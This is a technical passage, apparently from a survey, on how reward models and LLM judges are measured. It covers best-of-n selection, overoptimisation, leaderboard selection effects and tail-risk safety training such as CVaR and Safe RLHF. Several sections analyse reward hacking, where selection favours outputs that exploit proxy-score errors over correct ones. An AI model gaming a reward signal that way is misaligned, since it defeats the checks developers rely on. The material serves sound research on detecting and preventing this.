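Fang and colleagues show that the bell-curve model's predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same number. More data can't fix this weakness. For example, the model predicts a 76% preference for the first of two replies whether their means are 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, or 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

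Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, doesn't change how replies rank by mean or by quantile. But raters compare replies only with others to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own constant and multiplier. A rule such as "block any reply whose 0.01 quantile is below −5" would then be stricter for some prompts than for others, and nobody could tell from the comparisons.

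Fang and colleagues' solution is to ask two more questions about each reply, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and q₁ and q₂ are the shares of people who place the reply above each, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

μ = τ₁ + σ × Φ⁻¹(q₁)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. Put "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1. If 84% of people find a reply acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it good, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The calculation depends on opinions following a bell curve, which the clustered ratings in HelpSteer2 call into question.

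The experiments don't fully test this idea, because the extra labels came from other reward models and judges instead of people. With labels from one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on the RewardBench test, compared with 71.7% with standard Bradley–Terry training. On a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% with standard training. The gain on RewardBench may come from information in the judge's labels about what a good reply looks like, rather than from a better measurement of human disagreement.

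*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses quality labels (good, normal and bad), in its case to train a categorical model. It shows that training pushes the preferred reply's ratings towards the top of the scale and the rejected reply's towards the bottom. A narrow predicted distribution can therefore result from training on one-sided labels, so it doesn't prove that people agree.

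Even a correct distribution of users' reactions to each reply would not show whether the same people are annoyed each time. Suppose each of two replies pleases half of the users and annoys the other half. A chatbot that gives both could annoy every user once or the same half twice. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that comparisons between two outputs can't reveal such patterns in a standard bell-curve model, and instead uses data in which people choose the best of three.

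### The mode, median and mean of a judge's grade

When a judge grades a reply from 1 to 9, it computes a probability for each grade. Greedy decoding reports the most probable one. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the mean or any other summary without running the judge again.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these summaries. They used four judges on pairs of replies where people had already marked the better one, and counted a tie as half right. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, which covered three ways of asking for a verdict, five sets of pairs, and judging with and without written reasoning. When the judges graded each reply separately and without written reasoning, their accuracy was:

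| Summary of the grades | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| Median | 84.6% | 80.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| 1st percentile | 84.3% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole grade | 85.2% | 80.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Mean minus a penalty for low grades | 88.4% | 83.4% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

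Rounding the mean to a whole grade removes most of its advantage, which suggests that the advantage comes mainly from allowing fractional grades. Suppose a judge gives one reply a 7 with probability 5%, an 8 with 55% and a 9 with 40%. It gives another reply a 7 with 40%, an 8 with 55% and a 9 with 5%. The mode and median are 8 for both replies, so they tie on those measures, but their means are 8.35 and 7.65. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out more generally that taking the mode gives very different distributions the same grade.

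Ties explain nearly all of the gap in accuracy between the mode and the mean. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better reply 72% of the time. A tie counts as 50%, so breaking the ties with the mean adds 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 of the 4.0 points in the gap. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. When the modes didn't tie, they were about as accurate as the means.

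A finer scale helps the median but not the mode. With grades from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's medians tied on 9% of pairs instead of 17%, and their accuracy rose to 85.2%. Its modes tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%. One possible reason is that the judge puts much of its probability on a few numbers, such as 80 and 85.

Subtracting a penalty for the chance of low grades changed accuracy by less than a point, so there is only weak evidence that caution makes a judge more accurate. The 1st percentile did better than the median with Llama, partly because it tied less often. A low percentile of a judge's grades reflects the judge's uncertainty about one reply and gives no information about the rare harmful replies the model might produce to the same prompt.

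For GPT-4o, the choice between mode and mean mattered much less when it judged replies together. Grading two replies side by side on RewardBench, it scored 87.4% with the mode and 87.6% with the mean. When it ranked whole lists of replies, the two results were within a point of each other. Small judges usually still did much better with the mean when picking the better of two replies. For example, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench without written reasoning was 58.9% with the mode and 68.6% with the mean.

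This gap arises because the order of presentation can change a judge's verdict. Evaluators therefore usually ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose the judge prefers reply A with probability 90% in one order and 40% in the other. If evaluators take a verdict each time, each reply gets one vote and they tie. If they average the probabilities first, A wins with 65%. Llama's mode came from separate verdicts and its mean from averaged probabilities, so only the mode lost accuracy to such ties. In a test where Llama could answer "better", "equal" or "worse", averaging the probabilities before taking the mode raised the mode's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

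### Why written reasoning narrows the grades

Evaluators often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before grading. This made the grades less spread out in every case that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured. On the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

A judge that writes an explanation before grading could have written many different ones. Suppose half of them would praise a reply's clarity and lead to an 8, and half would criticise an error and lead to a 4. Without written reasoning, the judge may give both grades a probability near 50%, with a mean of 6. Once it has written the praise, nearly all the probability moves to 8. The probabilities now reflect only the small variation that remains after that one explanation, so the grade looks more certain, even though the judge could just as easily have written the criticism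 and given a 4.

When the four judges graded replies separately, leaving out the reasoning raised their accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points using the mean and 1.4 using the mode. Most of the gain came from the three small judges, and GPT-4o's accuracy using the mean rose by only 0.6 points. Small judges needed the reasoning when they chose the better of two replies. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing.

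The experiment used one greedy explanation per verdict. Sampling several explanations and averaging their grades would restore the lost variation, but Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test this. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a similar method that averages the grades from eight sampled completions. If single grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an average of eight has a standard error of about 0.3. Averaging sampled grades also works for judges whose providers don't reveal token probabilities.

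The exact figures may not carry over to the strongest current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and these newer models usually reason before they answer. The general result has held up in newer work. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores calculated from the whole distribution usually outperform a single decoded grade. It also finds that the best range of grades varies between judges and data sets, so an evaluator has to test the scale before relying on it.

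### Does a judge's spread match people's disagreement?

If a judge gives a reply an 8 with probability 60% and a 4 with probability 40%, that split reflects its uncertainty about the grade. These probabilities don't necessarily match the shares of people who would give each grade. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the split in people's judgments. It used models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies.

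One method was to ask the model for the percentage of people who would choose a label. The other was to ask ten times for the label people would most likely choose, and count the answers. Asking for a percentage was more accurate in 98% of the comparisons on examples where people were closely divided. A model that correctly expects a 60–40 split should name the majority label all ten times, so repeated sampling from a judge can make people look nearly unanimous when they are not.

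On the closely divided examples, models trained to reason through reinforcement learning with checkable answers did better than ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. But prompting ordinary chat models to reason first improved their results in 70% of comparisons, so written reasoning by itself doesn't stop a model from predicting disagreement. In a small sample of cases, Ni and colleagues found that the models trained to reason usually assumed everyone would apply the labelling instructions the same way.

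The test on divided examples favours predictions near 50%, because the researchers chose examples where the minority share was between a third and a half. A program that always answered "50%" would never be wrong by more than 17 percentage points, while even the best language model was wrong by 18 points on average for chatbot replies. On randomly selected replies, where always answering "50%" would not help, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23. An evaluator who needs to know how people would split over a reply still has to ask several people.

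## What happens when a reward model picks the best of n outputs?

A system that uses best-of-n samples n outputs to a prompt, scores each with a reward model, and shows the user only the one with the highest proxy reward. Users therefore see draws from the distribution of the highest-scoring of n outputs, which depends on the reward model and n as well as on the language model's own output distribution.

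### Where the chosen output ranks

If a share u of all outputs score below some level, the chance that n independent samples all score below it is uⁿ. It follows that the chosen output's average quantile among the proxy scores is n/(n + 1):

| n | Average quantile of the chosen output | Chance that it comes from the top 1% of proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 4% |
| 16 | 94% | 15% |
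| 64 | 98% | 47% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 92% |

An average over single samples therefore describes a best-of-n product poorly. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are harmful. Best-of-16 will almost never show one if the reward model gives those replies its lowest scores, but 15% of users will see one if it gives them its highest.

A best-of-n score poorly describes the quality of a single answer. If true rewards are normally distributed and the reward model ranks outputs perfectly, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is the average reward a user gets from asking once.

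### Why true reward rises and then falls

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a model with only five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The reward model is nearly right about a, b and c, but overrates two rare outputs, d and e. If F is the probability of an output or any that score lower, and G is the probability of those that score lower, best-of-n chooses the output with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. For c with n = 8, that is 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 55%. The same formula gives the averages:

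| n | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Chance of c | Chance of d or e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 28% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 44% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 28% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 49% | 48% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 27% | 73% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With a few samples, d and e seldom appear, so the reward model usually has only a, b and c to choose from, and it picks the best of them. With 32 samples, at least one d or e appears 73% of the time, and the reward model picks it. True reward peaks at n = 8, is below the single-sample average from n = 87 onwards, and approaches 0.10 as the reward model picks e more and more often. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show this decline. A perfect checker, which pass@k assumes, would pick c whenever it appeared, and true reward would climb towards 0.90.

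This reward model would do well on an ordinary test. Given two different outputs drawn at random, it scores the better one higher 94% of the time. Its mistakes involve outputs that make up only 4% of samples, so they hardly affect an average over pairs.

If the overrated output is common, true reward may not rise. Wahi's second reward model gives the highest score to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of all samples. True reward then falls from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2 and to 0.05 at n = 4.

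### How far selection can go in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall with real language models. A fixed reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the true reward, and they trained the proxy reward models on its preferences. They described the true gain from best-of-n by

gain = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

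Here d² is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection moves the output distribution from the original. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d² grows roughly with the logarithm of n, d only about doubles between n = 16 and n = 8,192. With the amount of training data held constant, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, which made the peak predictable for a new size.

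They found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and tested best-of-n with n up to 8,192. Each proxy's highest true gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

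√(ln M) grows very slowly, rising by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. But ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The comparisons also came from a reward model, and human preferences may behave differently.

### Correct and incorrect answers compete for the top score

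For problems with a right answer, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores higher than the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out which of the two scores higher as n grows.

Let p be the chance that one sample is correct, and a the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. With two samples, the accuracy is

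p² + 2p(1 − p)a

which is higher than p if a is above one half. The first step up or down therefore depends on how the reward model ranks ordinary pairs. Large n depends on the upper tails. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m draws is about μ + σ√(2 ln m). The mean contributes a fixed amount and the spread contributes more and more, so the group with the larger spread eventually wins even if its mean is lower. This gives four patterns:

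| Does a random correct answer usually outscore an incorrect one? | Which group has the stronger upper tail? | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises steadily towards 100% |
| No | Correct | Falls at first, then rises |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| No | Incorrect | Falls steadily |

The third pattern is what researchers call reward hacking. With bell curves, it occurs when correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones have the larger spread. The two groups' highest scores are then about equal at

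n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose correct answers lead by 1 point on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If theirs is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore turn a harmless budget into a harmful one. The formula also leaves out p, so it gives only a rough location for the turn.

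Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model, with 10,000 recorded answers per pair. They scored the answers with six reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is the condition for reward hacking. Accuracy sometimes rose, sometimes levelled off and sometimes fell. It was usually well below the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the n.

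They also propose a rule for deciding when to stop sampling without knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. It stops sampling if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples so far. With RAMO, the reward model where hacking was most frequent, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on the data where best-of-n declined, but it brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising.

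The rule fails if incorrect answers score higher on average, because the program then labels the curves the wrong way round. The program also chooses from everything it sampled before stopping, so when n* is 7 it still picks the best of at least 32 outputs, well past the turning point.

### Are reward models reliable at the top of their range?

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, test the top of the range directly. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at proxy quantile u. Best-of-n then has the average true reward

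V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the chosen output's quantile. If Q never falls as u rises, V never falls as n rises, so V can fall only if higher-scoring outputs are worse over some range of scores. Only the order of the scores matters, since doubling every score leaves each quantile unchanged. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n is in the hundreds.

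They applied this to a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, 13 reward models and five kinds of task. For each of the 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than an average answer. This happened in six pairings, all on the programming task. Accuracy with one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points compared with a single random answer.

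Yano and colleagues took the larger spread in the scores of incorrect answers as a sign that reward hacking is frequent, whereas Gui and colleagues found it to be rare. Both can be right, because incorrect answers with a wide tail of scores may outscore the correct ones only after thousands of samples, and a pool of 32 answers is too small to show that.

Gui and colleagues turned the check into a limit on n, using half of the data to detect the fault and choose the limit, and the other half to measure the benefit. Compared with best-of-32, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points over all 65 pairings and 9.2 points over the six faulty ones. The reward models' ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs was almost as good as the check at the top at predicting where a limit would help. Ordinary accuracy would have failed in Wahi's example, so the common faults in this collection were apparently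 not confined to a small fraction of outputs at the top.

The format of the reward model's input can also matter. On 500 competition mathematics problems with 256 answers each, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline when the Tulu-3 reward model received both question and answer. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. There was no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question and the conversation format stayed intact, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed more to the decline than the missing question did.

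### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if its probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true reward plus an error. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true reward, a high enough score can guarantee any desired level of average true reward (their proof also needs true reward to have no upper limit and slightly stronger conditions on the tails). If the errors have much heavier tails than true reward, an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error, so the outputs with the highest scores are no better on average than a random output.

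Suppose a reward model has a bug that adds 100 points to the score of one reply in 10,000, far more than any difference in quality does, and that these replies are of average quality. Best-of-10 picks one of them 0.1% of the time, best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 nearly always does. At that point, the selected reply is on average no better than one chosen at random.

Kwa and colleagues prove a worse result for training with a KL penalty, which developers use to keep a model close to its original behaviour. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, with no true improvement. Suppose the original model gives a certain reply with a probability of one in a million, and that reply scores a million points. If training raises the probability to one in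 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.006, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2.

Best-of-n cannot make that change, because it raises the probability of any output by a factor of at most n. Best-of-2 would show the million-point reply at most twice in a million times, which adds one point to the average. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive a general limit. It applies if the probability of a reward beyond t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), for some constants K and θ. The average reward from best-of-n then grows no faster than about

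(ln n)^(1/θ)

A bell curve has θ = 2, and values below 1 mean heavy tails. With θ = 0.5, going from 100 samples to 10,000 multiplies this expression by only 4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under these conditions. The conditions exclude even heavier tails, such as power laws.

But their limit keeps the proxy reward used for selection from growing extremely large, without guaranteeing any true gain. The reward model with the 100-point bug meets their conditions because its extra score is bounded, yet best-of-100,000 still produces no true gain. Best-of-n therefore avoids the failure in which a tiny change in behaviour produces an enormous score, but it can still lose all its benefit at large n.

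It is unclear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores were close to a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only small gains in reward, and these came from texts that the chat model would almost never write. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so it could have missed a bug like the one above.

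True reward can decline even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues think the declines Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depended on true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can do worse than choosing at random if errors follow a bell curve and vary most for poor outputs. Yano and colleagues found that many real scores do vary more for incorrect answers than for correct ones.

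### Penalising unusual outputs

Pessimistic selection lowers the scores that are least trustworthy before choosing. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a measure of how unusual an answer is. The program then picks the answer with the highest value of

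proxy reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives accuracy at the best n for each method, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

| What selects the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
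| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

At n = 512, the penalty adds 9.6 points on GSM8K. The gain is 3.3 points over the reward model alone at its best n, so much of the 9.6 points recovers losses that a smaller n would have avoided. But finding the best n requires known correct answers, and the choice of n matters much less with the penalty.

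On the other two benchmarks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Using the reward model's scores made the selection worse there, so the results are better evidence against that reward model than for combining it with a penalty. A penalty on unusual answers will also reject some that are unusually good. The method also requires choosing λ, which affects accuracy. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with a fairly strong one, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone.

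A simpler remedy is to pick among the n outputs at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that this reduces over-optimisation most when the reward model is poor. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a variant based on ranks gained 9.2 points on the six faulty pairings, about as much as their limits on n, without requiring those pairings to be identified first.

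### Picking the best of several model versions

A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score is also reporting a maximum. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), a website that ranks models from users' votes. Some companies could test many versions privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from the site's operators, the study's simulation shows a gain of 100 points from testing 20 versions. On the site's Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

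LMArena disputes the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. LMArena also objects that the 100-point simulation just takes the highest of several draws from a bell curve, so its result depends entirely on the assumed spread.

Both figures are consistent with picking the highest of several scores. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.2 standard errors too high, or 14 points, which is close to the operators' figure of 11. For the best of 20 versions to gain 100 points, their scores need a standard deviation of about 54 points. Random error alone would be that large if each version had only about 40 votes. With thousands of votes each, the spread would have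 to come mostly from differences between the versions themselves.

The operators' simulation used identical versions, so it measured only luck, whose effect shrinks as new votes arrive. If 3,000 early votes inflate a score by 11 points, another 27,000 unbiased votes reduce the inflation to about 1 point. When versions differ in quality, the winner keeps its lead with new voters. If the true scores of a company's 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and it publishes the best one, that version will score about 40 points above the company's own average. A rival of equal skill that submits a single version will, on average, score about 40 points lower.

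A lasting lead on the site can still overstate general quality, because voters' preferences are a proxy too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that access to more of the site's data can raise a model's relative performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts, and calls the result overfitting to the site. According to The Decoder, the site's operators wrote on X that helping models to suit millions of people's preferences is a good thing. More votes can't settle that disagreement. Settling it would take a separate test that the developers had not used to choose between their versions.

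## Can average reward rise while severe harms remain?

Besides selecting among a language model's outputs, developers use reward models to train the model itself, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The goal of this training is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Only the average reward counts, so raising 99% of replies by 1 point and lowering the other 1% by 50 points is an improvement of 0.49 points.

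Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adds a second model that scores how harmful each reply is. This score is the reply's cost, and training must keep

average cost ≤ τ

As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, this cap controls a single statistic of the costs. Suppose τ is 1, one model's replies always cost 1, and another's cost 0 in 99% of cases and 100 in the rest:

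| | Steady model | Risky model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| Median cost | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 10% (CVaR) | 1 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 1% (CVaR) | 1 | 100 |
| Replies costing 100, per million | 0 | 10,000 |

Both models meet the cap. If the risky one earned slightly more reward, training would favour it.

### When safe replies pay for harmful ones

A cap on the average harm score limits how often severe harm can occur, provided scores can't be negative. With an average of 1, at most 1% of replies can score 100 or more, and with an average of 0.01, at most one in 10,000 can. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that the cap guarantees little more, because a share α of cases can exceed a threshold whenever α times the threshold is below the cap.

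Safe RLHF lacks even this limit, because safe replies can have negative costs. If 90% of replies have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 45, the average is zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Late in its Safe RLHF training run, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe. Only a few were unsafe when training used a rule that treats every negative cost as zero, so that very safe replies can't offset unsafe ones.

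Entesari and Fazlyab apply a similar idea to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on new data and may weaken its refusals. They want at most 5% of safety examples to get noticeably worse, meaning that the probability of the desired reply falls by more than about 10%. A yes-or-no count gives the training program no direction in which to adjust the model, so they use a stricter condition. With their settings it amounts to

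average of max(d, 0) ≤ 0.005

where d is the fall in the log probability of the desired reply. This is still an average, but improvements on some examples can't offset damage to others. They report that the method beat seven existing defences on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

### Training on the worst cases

Another remedy is to maximise CVaR instead of the overall average. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) did this with the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J. The model completed a batch of prompts, and a classifier scored the completions. At first the model learned from the whole batch, so that training included successes. The program then gradually dropped the highest-scoring completions until only the lowest-scoring share remained.

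The tasks were to finish film reviews positively and to continue online comments without toxic language. These are average scores on the hardest test prompts, where higher is better:

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | CVaR training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

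The toxicity gains were large compared with the variation between three training runs. The GPT-2 film-review gain was less certain, and the GPT-J result comes from one run. CVaR training also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.

The "worst cases" here were mostly difficult prompts. Each completion was compared with completions of other prompts, so completions of a review that began with insults were likely to end up in the tail. The test also averaged over difficult prompts, so it shows better typical behaviour on them but can't show whether rare bad replies to ordinary prompts became rarer.

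Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead sample several replies to each prompt and work on the worst fraction α of those. They use an equivalent formula for CVaR:

CVaR = maximum over η of [ η − (1/α) × average of max(η − score, 0) ]

Only scores below the threshold η add to the penalty, and a small network learns that threshold. For the risky model above, with cost as a negative score and α at 1%, setting η to 0 gives −(0.01 × 100)/0.01, or −100.

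Their model also takes α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. The main experiments used a very small model, with 70 million parameters. Each cell gives the average score of the worst 20% of outputs, then of the worst 80%:

| Training | Harmlessness | Low toxicity | Positive film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 / −2.38 | −0.460 / −0.400 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
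| Fixed α of 0.9 (close to the average) | 5.57 / 8.74 | −0.292 / −0.094 | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| Fixed α of 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | −0.105 / −0.086 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 / 9.19 | −0.105 / −0.083 | 0.67 / 0.90 |

On film reviews, training for something close to the average score raised the score of the worst 80% of outputs but left the worst 20% lower than before training. These figures don't clearly show the average rising while the tail got worse, because they can't all describe the same outputs. If the worst 20% average 0.29 and the worst 80% average 0.89, the rest of that 80% must average 1.09, but the scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1. Each film-review score for the trained models also varied by about 0.2 or more between training runs.

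The other two tasks show no such conflict. Near-average training also improved the worst 20%, and training on the worst 10% did even better on both measures. Both measures use a harmlessness scale, so they don't show whether the more cautious training made the replies less helpful.

An α of 0.1 is also much too large to isolate the rare harms that matter in a large deployment. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, only one in 1,000 of the worst 10% is harmful, so CVaR at this level still averages each harmful reply with 999 harmless ones.

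### Comparing whole cost distributions

A developer could instead require the trained model's costs to be no higher than the starting model's at any quantile. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. Chittepu and colleagues measure the improvement as

∫ max( Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q), 0 ) dq, for q from 0 to 1

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and training must raise this to a chosen minimum.

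The formula counts only the quantiles where the trained model is better. If the starting model were the steady one above and training produced the risky one, costs would fall by 1 point at 99% of quantiles. The formula would give an improvement of 0.99, and the new costs of 100 at the other 1% would not reduce it. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk therefore also requires that the trained model be no worse at any quantile. They say training typically comes close to meeting this condition.

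They can also give some quantiles more weight. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the risky model's improvement would be zero. They tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B and compared them with Safe RLHF. The table includes four of them, and the last column comes from a separate judge's comparisons on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that played no part in training:

| Training | Safe replies on BeaverTails | Less harmful / tied / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
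|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Dominance, one quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Dominance, worst cases only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Dominance, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The equal weighting did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains seem to come from emphasising the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions. The CVaR version cut unsafe replies from 7% to 3%, though the model that judged them had also supplied the training signal. On HarmBench its lead was small compared with the variation between training runs.

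The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though the costs in its tail were lower and more of its replies were safe. A developer who compared only average costs would have rejected it. But its replies beat Safe RLHF's on helpfulness less than half of the time, so it gave up some reward.

### Teaching a second model to find bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when that reply appears in a sample. Training therefore reduces bad replies more slowly as they become rarer.

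Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find such replies. It aims to give each reply a probability proportional to

P(reply) × exp(−b × reward)

where P is the main model's probability and b sets how strongly to favour low rewards. Suppose a bad reply has a probability of one in 10,000 and a reward of −5, and all other replies have a reward of 5. With b at 1, an ideal second model would produce the bad reply 69% of the time. The program lowers the main model's probability of the replies found this way, while ordinary training continues alongside. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling also draws from a model that misbehaves more often, but only to measure the harm.

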